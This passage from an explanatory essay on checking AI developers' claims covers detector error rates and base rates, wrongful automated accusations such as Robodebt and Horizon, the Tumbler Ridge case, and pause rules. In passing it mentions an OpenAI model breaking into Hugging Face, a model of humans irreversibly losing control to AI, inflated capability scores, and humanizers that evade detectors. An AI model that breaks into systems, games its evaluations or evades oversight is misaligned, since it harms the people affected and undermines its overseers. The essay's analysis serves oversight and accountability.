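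Independent measurements need far fewer models, as the three diesel cars showed. A data centre's records could provide an independent measurement of compute. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 30 days will perform about 10^25 operations. If a developer rented that much capacity for a run and declared half as much compute, the gap would need an explanation, which might be that the chips stood idle or did other work.

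To check a capability score, an outsider could buy ordinary access to the released model and give it new tasks of similar difficulty without telling the developer. The outsider should also give the old and new tasks to other companies' models, which would serve as a comparison, as the BMW did. If every model did better on the new tasks, those tasks would probably just be easier, but if only one did, the reviewer would have good reason to examine how its developer obtained the official score.

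## Error rates and the innocent people a detector flags

There are too few frontier models for most statistics, but a detector that scans a million accounts produces plenty of data. Its performance is usually measured by its sensitivity, which is the share of guilty cases it flags, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent cases it flags. To work out how likely a flagged person is to be guilty, a company also needs the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are guilty.

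### How many flagged people are guilty

Suppose 100 of the 1,000,000 accounts in the sample framework belong to people who want help with weapons. The detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 95 guilty people and about 1,000 innocent ones, so only about 9% of the people it flags are guilty.

This share is the positive predictive value (PPV). Let b be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. The chance that a randomly chosen account is both guilty and flagged is b × s, and the chance that it is innocent and flagged is (1 − b) × f. The guilty share of all flagged accounts is therefore

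PPV = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

With b at 0.0001, s at 0.95 and f at 0.001, this gives 0.087. Perfect sensitivity would raise it only to 0.091. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.004% would help far more. The detector would then flag only about 40 innocent people, and about 70% of the people it flagged would be guilty.

The table shows the PPV for different numbers of malicious accounts, assuming that the detector always catches 95% of them.

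| Malicious accounts per million | False-positive rate 0.1% | False-positive rate 0.01% | False-positive rate 0.004% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9% | 9% | 19% |
| 100 | 9% | 49% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 49% | 90% | 96% |

A company rarely knows how many of its users are malicious, so it can't look up its detector's PPV in a table like this. But it can estimate the PPV by thoroughly investigating a random sample of the accounts it has flagged.

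A seller could truthfully call the original detector 99.9% accurate, since it classifies about 999,000 of the million accounts correctly. But a detector that never flagged anyone would be more accurate, at 99.99%.

People also confuse the false-positive rate with the chance that a flag is wrong. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, veryfineprint, who organises a romance-book community, gives the claimed false-positive rate of Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, as 1 in 10,000. The post takes this to mean that only one in 10,000 flagged texts is by a human. In the sample framework, a detector with that rate would flag about 100 innocent people and 95 guilty ones, so slightly more than half of its flags would be wrong.

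Pangram's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) argues that a competitor's false-positive rate of 9.24% is too high to be practical, because humans write most documents and so most flagged documents would be theirs. With a sensitivity of 95%, this is true as long as AI wrote less than about 9% of the documents. The share of documents written by AI has since risen in many places. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. At that rate, about three-quarters of the same detector's flags would be right. People seeking help with weapons are presumably much rarer, so a detector that looks for them needs a far lower false-positive rate.

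### When to act on a flag

Whether a 9% chance of guilt is enough depends on what the company does to the people it flags. Let p be the probability that a flagged person is guilty, C_FP the cost of acting against an innocent person, and C_FN the cost of leaving a guilty one alone. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

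p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a missed case does 50 units of harm, wrongly closing an account does 1, and wrongly reporting someone to the police does 20. The company should then close an account when the chance of guilt is above 1/51, or about 2%, and report the person only when it is above 20/70, or about 29%. If the chance of guilt is 9%, the company should close the account but not call the police. If it is 70%, the company could do both.

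Closing all the flagged accounts causes about 1,000 units of harm to innocent people, while leaving them open causes 95 × 50 = 4,750 units of harm. Reporting all the flagged users to the police would cause about 20,000. Reporting would be justified only if the detector flagged fewer than about 240 innocent people, a false-positive rate below about 0.024%.

The harm figures are guesses, and different figures could change the decision. Closing the accounts stops being worthwhile if a wrong closure does more than 4.75 units of harm on average. A company that counts only its own losses might put that harm near zero, but a toxicologist who loses years of work with the account would put it much higher. Somebody other than the company should therefore have a say in the figure.

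The rule also assumes that acting prevents all the harm. A poisoner might simply open another account or use a competitor's model. If closing an account prevents only a tenth of the harm, it saves 5 units instead of 50, and the required probability rises to 1/6, or about 17%. A 9% chance of guilt is then too low to justify even closing the account. Likewise, if the company has already closed the account, the benefit of a police report is only the further harm it prevents.

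Most detectors produce a score, and the user chooses how high the score must be for a flag. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that an organisation first set a "policy cap", the highest false-positive rate it will accept. It then adjusts each detector to meet the cap and picks the one that misses the least AI-written text. They suggest a strict cap for education, where a false accusation can do serious harm. According to The Straits Times' *Grappling with homework scams, US universities shun AI detectors*, a growing number of universities, including Yale and Cornell, have banned or discouraged using detectors as the main evidence of cheating.

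### Why a second test may not help

One remedy is to test the flagged people again. If the second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's errors, it will flag about 90 of the 95 guilty people and 1 of the 1,000 innocent ones. About 99% of the people flagged twice would then be guilty.

But the detector may keep flagging the same innocent people. A toxicologist asks about poisons every week, so a detector that reacts to such questions will probably flag her each time. If every repeat of the test flags the same 1,000 innocent people, the guilty share stays at about 9%. Even if a second test flags only a fifth of them, the guilty share rises to just 31%.

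Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, found that different detectors tended to wrongly flag the same essays. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays on average. All seven wrongly flagged the same 18 essays, compared with about 3 at most if their errors had been independent.

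Two detectors' errors may be more independent if the detectors work differently. Visokay and colleagues compared a detector they describe as a trained classifier with one based on perplexity, using 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare. The detectors had 5,278 false positives in common, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. Requiring both to flag a page would therefore have prevented most false positives.

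Combining several detection results can also raise the false-positive rate. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, trained 23 detectors, one for each of 23 AI models, and set each to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. When they counted an abstract as AI-written if any detector flagged it, they wrongly flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts. Similarly, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that when university applicants submit several essays, the false-positive rate is higher per applicant than per essay.

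When a second detector clears someone the first one flagged, the first may still be right, because the second may miss more AI text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that the detector GPTZero cleared 108 of 500 articles that another detector, Pangram, had labelled AI-generated. In a later test, reported in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026), GPTZero missed more than twice as many AI rewrites as Pangram did. GPTZero may therefore have missed AI text in many of the 108 articles it cleared.

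### Tests of AI-text detectors

Detectors of AI-written text are a useful case because researchers can measure their false positives fairly well. Almost all text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was written by humans, so a detector that flags it is almost certainly wrong.

When Liang and colleagues ran their study, many detectors looked for low perplexity, meaning predictable text. People writing in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words, which makes their text more predictable. To test whether this explained the false positives on TOEFL essays, the researchers asked ChatGPT to give the essays a native speaker's word choices. The average false-positive rate fell from 61% to 12%, so writers could lower their risk of a false accusation by using AI. When the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the words in essays by American eighth-graders, the share flagged rose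 from 5% to 57%.

The samples were small, and most of the seven detectors relied on GPT-2, which was already an old model. The results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of how often detectors err, but detectors can still falsely flag text that is predictable for other reasons. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist, told NPR in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) that language models also tend to rate text from their own training data as unusually predictable. This could explain why a detector in late 2022 rated a passage from Janelle Shane's 2019 book about AI as machine-generated with 98.7% confidence.

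Newer detectors do much better on old text written by people. Jabarian and Imas tested 1,992 passages from novels, news, blogs, résumés and reviews. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used 495 passages by 99 well-known writers, and Karr and colleagues used 306 academic abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Nakajima and Mizuno submitted 5,000 scientific abstracts to Pangram, and Visokay and colleagues submitted 20,100 web pages.

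| Test | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, 2023 | Average of seven | 61% of 91 |
| Jabarian and Imas, 2025 | Pangram | 0 of 1,992 |
| | OriginalityAI | 0.1% |
| | GPTZero | 0.7% |
| | RoBERTa (free, older) | 95% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Pangram and GPTZero | 0 of 495 each |
| | Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Karr and colleagues, 2026 | Pangram and GPTZero | 0 of 306 each |
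| Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026 | Pangram | 1 of 5,000 (0.02%) |
| Visokay and colleagues, 2026 | Pangram | 2 of 20,100 (0.01%) |

The figures from Jabarian and Imas are for a threshold halfway up each detector's scale. The tests also used different versions of the detectors.

A detector can make no errors in a small sample and still have too high an error rate. By the 3/n rule for failed attacks, no errors in 1,992 texts means the false-positive rate is probably below about 0.15%. At that rate, the detector in the sample framework would flag 1,500 innocent people. To show that the rate is below 0.004%, a tester would need about 75,000 human texts without a single false flag. Jabarian and Imas's strictest policy cap, 0.01%, is too low to test with their data, because it allows only a fifth of an error in 1,992 passages. Rounding can hide errors too. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026)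 gives a false-positive rate of 0.00% for the recent Pangram 4.1, but a rate just under 0.005% would also round to that and would mean about 50 false flags per million innocent people.

Pangram puts the false-positive rate of its Pangram 4 detector at 0.0041%, or about one in 24,000 documents, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* reports that the figure comes from a million samples of English web text, which would be enough to measure such a low rate.

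Visokay and colleagues found two errors in 20,100 pages, which is consistent with this claim but also with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.001% to 0.036%. In the sample framework, a rate at the top of that range would produce about 360 wrong flags, and only 21% of those flagged would be guilty, a share too low for a police report. The independent evidence supports the view that Pangram rarely flags ordinary human writing, but doesn't confirm the exact figure.

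### False refusals by misuse classifiers

The company in the sample framework can't use Pangram's error rate as an estimate of its own, because recognising an AI's style is a different task from recognising a would-be poisoner. It also has no equivalent of text from before ChatGPT to test on, since nobody has a large collection of accounts whose owners are certainly harmless.

AI developers sometimes publish a related number, the share of ordinary requests that a misuse classifier blocks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that classifiers meant to block dangerous help raised refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 0.05% for a later system. These figures don't separate correct refusals from mistaken ones, but since very few users want such help, most are probably mistaken.

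A company can tolerate many more false refusals than wrongly closed accounts, because someone who is refused can usually rephrase the question or look elsewhere. If a wrong refusal does 0.01 units of harm and a missed case still does 50, refusing is worthwhile even if only one blocked request in 5,000 is dangerous.

False flags do more harm when a company uses them for something more serious than refusing a request, such as closing an account. The 0.05% rate is per request, and people make many requests. If the errors are independent, someone who makes 1,000 harmless requests in a year has a 39% chance of at least one false refusal. A company that closed every account after its first refusal could then shut out about 390,000 of every million innocent people who make that many requests. In practice, the errors probably concentrate on fewer people, such as biologists, who may get refusals every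 day while most other users never see one.

### What a reviewer should demand

The reviewer should ask for false-positive rates for each group the detector might treat differently. Suppose 1% of account holders work with dangerous substances, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of them but only 0.05% of everyone else. The overall false-positive rate is about 0.1%, but roughly half of the innocent people it flags come from that 1%.

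Text detectors wrongly flag some kinds of human writing more often than others. Of the 19 human passages that Originality.ai wrongly flagged in Epoch AI's test, 16 were fiction, although fiction made up a third of the sample. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram wrongly flagged 2.5% of restaurant reviews shorter than 50 words, despite its near-perfect record on longer texts. Neither test compared native and non-native writers, so they can't show whether the bias that Liang and colleagues found remains.

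Flag rates can also differ between groups because one group uses AI more. Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. They take this as a sign that detectors behave unevenly across fields. But Pangram flagged none of the theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so some of the difference may be because theologians use AI more than chemists do.

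The test cases should also resemble those the detector will face. Visokay and colleagues set an open version of Pangram to flag 1% of human texts in a standard benchmark. On real web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those in two languages. The false flags clustered on particular websites, which suggests the detector was reacting to page templates. If the detector in the sample framework had a false-flag rate of 4.5% instead of 0.1%, it would flag about 45,000 innocent people, and only one in 475 flagged people would be guilty.

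A realistic test has to use the same verdicts and units of text that the organisation will use. The study of admissions essays found much higher false-positive rates for Pangram when it counted a "mixed" verdict, meaning part human and part AI, as AI use. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer says that Pangram labelled a section of about 300 words from one of his essays as entirely AI-written, with high confidence. It then labelled the whole essay, about 5,000 words, as entirely human. He says he wrote all of it. An accuser may therefore be able to get the verdict they want by choosing which part to submit.

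The reviewer also needs results from tests run after people have adapted to the detector. In Epoch AI's tests, the three detectors caught almost everything that models wrote from a simple prompt, but missed 10% to 18% of the passages when the models were asked to imitate a particular author's style. "Humanizers", programs that disguise AI text, have had mixed results. Pangram caught nearly all the long passages that Jabarian and Imas put through one called StealthGPT. But when Karr and colleagues used another, Undetectable AI, both Pangram and GPTZero missed over 96% of the AI rewrites. Pangram says its newer version 4 catches about 99% of text from 13 common humanizers.

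Guilty people may evade a detector without trying, just by using a new model. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on each company's older models and tested them on its next model. Most still worked well, but detection of text from Meta's Muse Glimmer fell to 3.8%. Pangram also missed most of that model's rewrites.

Innocent people have no reason to adapt, so the detector's false-positive rate stays the same when malicious users learn to evade it. If evasion cuts the detector's sensitivity from 95% to 4% in the sample framework, it will catch 4 malicious users instead of 95 and still flag 1,000 innocent people. The guilty share of flagged people then falls from 9% to 0.4%.

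A detector can flag honest users more often than cheats. Karr and colleagues asked an AI model to improve the prose of human-written abstracts, and Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones. The model did more than correct grammar, so whether these flags were false depends on what the institution allows. An institution that permits such help but treats a flag as proof of cheating would punish many people who followed its rules, while missing most of those who used Undetectable AI.

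Finally, someone other than the seller should run the tests. A seller can choose texts that suit its detector, and it may have trained the detector on similar ones. Visokay and colleagues excluded a benchmark for this reason. Including it would have raised the open detector's estimated sensitivity to fully AI-written English text from about 73% to 90%. Outside testers often depend on the seller too, because they need access to its product. Karr and colleagues, whose findings were unflattering, thank Pangram for the use of its software.

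Independent test results also go out of date. Epoch AI recorded the exact versions it tested because companies can update their detectors without notice, and Nakajima and Mizuno recommend retesting a detector whenever a new language model comes out. A contract for a detector could require the seller to announce each update and let an outside tester rerun the test before the buyer acts on any new flags.

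## What inquiries found about wrongly accused people

A reviewer can use error rates to estimate how many innocent people a detector will flag, but not to predict what an organisation will then do to them. Official inquiries, audits and court judgments are better evidence of that because investigators can demand internal records and question the people responsible. None of the five cases below involves a frontier AI model, and some of the systems were very simple.

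### Five cases

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, it spread many people's income evenly over the financial year and based debts on the difference between this average and the income they had reported while on benefits. Suppose a woman had no income and claimed benefits for half the year, then earned $26,000 in a job in the other half. Her average is $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $13,000 while on benefits, even though she reported her income correctly.

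The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that the government's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

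The government had plenty of warning. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, dates the heavy public criticism to the end of 2016, three years before the scheme stopped. Tribunals had also repeatedly rejected averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Neither the ombudsman's office nor the information commissioner's stopped the scheme, and the commission criticised both, according to barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

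The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare-benefit claims staff should check, and one of the model's factors was whether the parent was a Dutch citizen. Officials often demanded a whole year's benefit back because of a small error, such as a parent's failure to prove that she had paid her full share of the costs. The affair affected tens of thousands of parents, many of whom owed tens of thousands of euros. In 2017 a lawyer inside the authority warned that it had wronged a group of parents, and the national ombudsman criticised the authority the same year. But the country's highest administrative court upheld the reading of the law under which a parent could lose the whole year's benefit over a small error until October 2019. A parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

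Michigan's unemployment agency relied largely on a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases between October 2013 and August 2015. The state then reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%. The agency later began reviewing another batch of about 28,000 cases, and by May 2017 it had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The public broadcaster WKAR (2017) gives a final count of about 44,000 reversals in more than 62,000 cases.

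Many of the accused faced penalties of four times the disputed sum, and the state took money from their wages and tax refunds. It later refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people. Records described by Government Technology, a trade publication, show that officials should have known about a data problem more than a year before they stopped the fully automatic findings in August 2015.

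In Britain, the Post Office's Horizon accounting software sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office held the postmasters who ran its branches responsible. Some had to repay small sums while others went to prison, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025). Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report* puts the number of postmasters awaiting justice at over 700. The inquiry found that the scandal may have led to more than 13 suicides. According to Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025), the inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, said that senior people knew Horizon had bugs but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

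The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report, published in July 2025, covers the human cost and compensation. The Post Office Project's *Inquiry Report 1* (2025) quotes the volume's finding that a number of postmasters had died during the inquiry, many without receiving all the money due to them. A year later, this volume was still the main item on the inquiry's home page, so the full account of why the failure lasted so long may take some time.

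In the fifth case, a professor at Adelphi University in New York gave a first-year student's essay a zero in November 2024 and reported him for using AI, because Turnitin's detector had scored the essay as 100% AI-generated. The student, who has autism and had worked on the essay with a university tutor, denied using AI. He also submitted results from two other detectors that both put the chance of AI writing at 0%. The university recorded a violation and sent him to a plagiarism workshop. A second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion, according to Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026).

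Newby sued Adelphi University over its finding that he had used AI. In January 2026, the judge in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026) annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear his record. She objected to how the university had handled the accusation, but did not decide whether he had used AI or how accurate Turnitin's AI detector is, so the ruling doesn't prevent universities from using detectors.

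### Why the accusations lasted

In each case, the accused had to disprove the result. Robodebt went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so people might need payslips that were five years old or more. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and postmasters had little access to the records that could have shown this. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that in 2014 Michigan's agency did not properly notify the people it had accused, so they could not appeal in time. At Adelphi, the professor told the student that the university's system "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again".

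The organisations also treated flags as findings without checking them first. A gap between someone's average income and reported income is a good reason to ask an employer for payroll records, but Robodebt could raise a debt without them. Australia and Michigan eventually brought back checks without giving up on detection. Australia stopped raising debts based solely on average income, and Michigan kept MiDAS but required a person to verify each finding of fraud.

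The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself, so the organisation that claimed to have lost money also decided whom to charge. Appeals were little help when the accuser decided them. At Adelphi, the officer who had issued the finding also handled the appeal and rejected it within two days. He wrote that a group of faculty had found the evidence sufficient, but Marber found that the officer had not considered the results from the other detectors.

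Independent appeals protected people better, but only those who managed to appeal. In Michigan, only 8% of appeals confirmed the fraud finding. The agency could have taken this as a sign that most of its other findings were wrong too, but it kept using the system. In Australia, each tribunal ruling against averaging also helped only one person, while the government kept using the method on everyone else.

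Human checks are also worth little if the checkers assume that the machine is right. In the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, Williams blamed "misplaced reliance" on Horizon's accuracy. Dutch officials could see that a claim had a high risk score but not why, so they had little basis for questioning it. In Michigan, people outside the agency also tended to believe the accusations. A lawyer there told Northern Express that clients' families assumed the clients must have done something wrong.

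Michigan also lacked a reliable count of its mistakes until it reviewed the cases with the US Department of Labor, more than a year after it had switched off the automatic findings. Counting complaints would have been a poor substitute, because the 62,000 cases in the final count all concerned people who had not appealed, and the state still reversed about 70% of them. A reversal means that the state could no longer defend its accusation, though it doesn't prove that the person was honest.

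A reviewer can turn these failures into questions about the detector in the sample framework.

| Question | Answer in the sample framework | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| What must a flagged person prove, and with what evidence? | That she is harmless, without access to the chats in her closed account | Give her the flagged chats and the reason for the closure |
| What has to happen between a flag and a penalty? | Nothing | Require evidence beyond the flag |
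| Who decides appeals, and does a successful one affect similar cases? | Nobody | Appoint someone outside the company who can reopen similar cases |
| How often do human checkers overrule the detector? | There are no checkers | Test them on accounts that the company knows are harmless |
| Who counts the mistakes? | Nobody | Investigate a random sample of flags and publish the results |

The first repair also tells a real poisoner what triggered the detector. The company could instead show the details to an independent adjudicator, but the accused would then find it harder to answer them.

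To test the checkers, company staff could create 100 harmless accounts and secretly add them to the queue as if the detector had flagged them. If the checkers confirm 60 of these flags, the human check removes only 40% of wrong flags of that kind.

### A flagged user whom OpenAI did not report

Caution about accusing people can also have terrible results. In June 2025 OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account in Canada for "furtherance of violent activities". It considered telling the police, but decided that the account did not meet its threshold for doing so and banned it, according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). On 10 February 2026 the user killed her mother and half-brother at home, six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT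 account* (2026) reports that she had got round the ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police named her.

The detector worked in this case, and people at OpenAI reviewed the flag. The dispute is about what they did next. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) gives the company's standard for telling the police as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Victims and their families allege that a safety team recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders vetoed it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI denies that the executive blamed in the lawsuits was involved in the decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for the failure to tell the police.

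British Columbia also sued OpenAI in September 2026. The case centres on a duty to warn that no court has applied to an AI company, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026). Applying it may discourage companies from looking for dangerous users. The South Korean lawyer 정 (2026) points out in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* that a company that looks for them could face more liability than one that never looks. He recommends that companies decide in advance who makes decisions about dangerous users and by what criteria, and that they record the reasons in a form that nobody can alter later.

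OpenAI has since made referrals easier. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-policy clinic, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it would report the same chats under its new rules. Under OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), a threat can count as credible and imminent even if the user has not discussed a target, means and timing. Trained staff assess flagged accounts in context, and the more serious cases are investigated further before any referral. This is much better than the sample framework, but OpenAI reviews the appeals itself, and a successful appeal against a ban can't undo a visit from the police.

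Several Canadian academics have warned against going further. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist, expects more wrong flags, according to CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026). He recalls that automatic reporting of child pornography caught parents who had photographed their child in the bath. Geist, a law professor, thinks governments should require companies to be open about their policies instead of lowering the threshold for reports. Diab, in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, worries that a legal duty to report would overwhelm the police with reports. He adds that the police and mental-health workers already knew a great deal about the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

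A referral can fail to prevent an attack even when the danger is real. The man who murdered three girls in Southport, England, in 2024 had been referred three times to Prevent, the government's anti-terrorism programme. A public inquiry found that he "could and should have been" stopped, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. So a call from OpenAI might not have saved the victims in Tumbler Ridge. But these are weaker reasons for not reporting a particular user if, as the lawsuits allege, the company's own reviewers wanted to report her.

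OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company gave no outcomes and no figure for an earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell whether the people referred were planning to kill someone or writing fiction, or how much difference the new rules made. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. To answer these questions, the report would need to include how many flagged accounts staff reviewed, how many they referred, and what the police found.

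Such figures matter because the known cases came to light through disasters. Governments rarely hold inquiries into detectors that work well, or into flagged users who went unreported and harmed no one. A reviewer therefore can't learn from the scandals in Australia and Britain how often detectors ruin innocent people, or from Tumbler Ridge how many of the users OpenAI chose not to report were dangerous. These cases show ways a system can fail, but a reviewer can't use them to decide where to set the threshold for calling the police.

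The sample framework has no procedure for calling the police. Under the harm figures used earlier for its detector, a report is worthwhile only if the chance of guilt is above 29%, and a flag alone means a 9% chance. If checkers cleared 80% of the innocent people and none of the guilty ones, the chance would rise to 32%, which is just enough. If they cleared only 40% of the innocent people, it would rise to 14%, and the company would be reporting about 600 innocent people. But the 29% threshold is based on a harm of 50 units for a missed case. If that harm were 200 units, as it might be for a mass shooting, the threshold would fall to about 9%, and reporting would be worthwhile even with the 600 wrong reports.

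## Weighing a pause against carrying on

A pause can hurt people, just as a wrong report to the police can. To judge whether a pause rule does more harm than good, a reviewer has to compare the expected harm of pausing with that of carrying on.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a model in the sample framework fails the gate. Let p be the chance that the hazard is real, H the harm if it is, r the share of that harm that a pause averts, and C the harm that the pause causes. Carrying on has an expected harm of p × H, and pausing has an expected harm of p × (1 − r) × H + C. Pausing is therefore better when

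p × r × H > C

If H is 1,000, r is 0.5 and C is 6, the two sides are equal when p is 6/500, or 1.2%, so the developer should pause even if it is 98% sure that the model is harmless. If rivals take over some of the work and r falls to 0.2, the break-even probability rises to 3%.

The answer also depends on whose losses are included. A developer that bears the whole cost of a pause but only a hundredth of the harm from a disaster has a break-even probability of 120%, so it would never pause out of self-interest.

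The share r depends heavily on how much safety research achieves during the pause, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research on stronger models. Its main figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published *How to pace the US frontier*. In the model, a developer at full speed takes 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. A 12-month pause at the start lowers this chance to 40%, a drop of 35 percentage points, so r is 35/75, or 47%.

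Gan set the productivity of safety research so that the model would produce the group's own guess of 40%, so this result isn't evidence that pauses work. The model is more useful for showing how much the result depends on that productivity. If safety research were half as productive, the same pause would lower the risk only to about 57%, and r would be 24%. If it achieved nothing, the pause would slightly increase the risk, because the existing AI model would remain dangerous while everyone waited.

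Gan's formula for the value of one more month of pause is

v = m × A − w

where m is the rate at which the month's research cuts all later hazard, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still with the current model. (Hazards add up over time, and a total of 1.386 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.) At the start, v is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. By month 16 it is negative, because the current model is already very dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

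### What a pause teaches

The developer may also learn something useful from a pause. If V is the value of that information, pausing is better when p × r × H + V > C.

Suppose p is 1%. A full pause would avert 5 units of expected harm and cost 6, so the developer should carry on. But suppose it could first stop for a few days, at a cost of 0.5, to run a test that catches 80% of real hazards and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. A bad result would raise p to about 14%, and the developer would then pause. A good result would lower p to about 0.2%, and it would carry on. The value of the test is

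0.01 × 0.8 × (500 − 6) − 0.99 × 0.05 × 6 ≈ 3.7

so the short stop is worthwhile even though the long one, without the test, is not.

If p were 20%, the same test would be useless for this decision. Even a good result would leave p at 5%, well above 1.2%, so the developer should pause either way. The test would also be useless if the developer had already decided to release the model. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about safety tests. In its model, a test can distinguish a terrible system from a tolerable one but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The best plan under that model is to launch soon if the system keeps passing its tests and wait if it keeps failing them, rather than fix a date in advance.

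Pausing also keeps choices open. A developer that stops this week can usually resume next week, but it can't take back weights that it has published. Keeping choices open is valuable only if the developer might learn something that would change its decision, so a reviewer shouldn't count the flexibility and the information as two separate benefits.

Carrying on can be informative too. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that learns about a technology both by waiting and by using it. With hindsight, it judges the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments premature, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. That verdict dates from June 2026, a month before OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face. A good outcome also doesn't prove that the risk was worth taking. Still, the value of what researchers learned from the stronger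 models counts against a pause.

### Rules that check too often

Under a pause rule, someone has to keep checking for danger, and frequent checks can cause too many stops. Medical researchers face this problem when they decide whether to end a trial early. Suppose a drug makes no difference. A single test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of finding one. If the researchers look at the accumulating data five times and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false stop rises to about 14%. This is lower than the 23% for five independent tests because each look includes the data from earlier ones.

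In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a solution that requires much stronger evidence at the early looks. With five looks, the researchers stop at look k only if the difference between the two groups, divided by its standard error, is beyond 2.04 × √(5/k) in either direction. This keeps the total chance of a false stop at 5%.

| Look | Share of data collected | Usual limit for Z | O'Brien-Fleming limit | Chance of exceeding the O'Brien-Fleming limit at this look |
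|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.96 | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 1.96 | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 1.96 | 2.63 | 0.8% |
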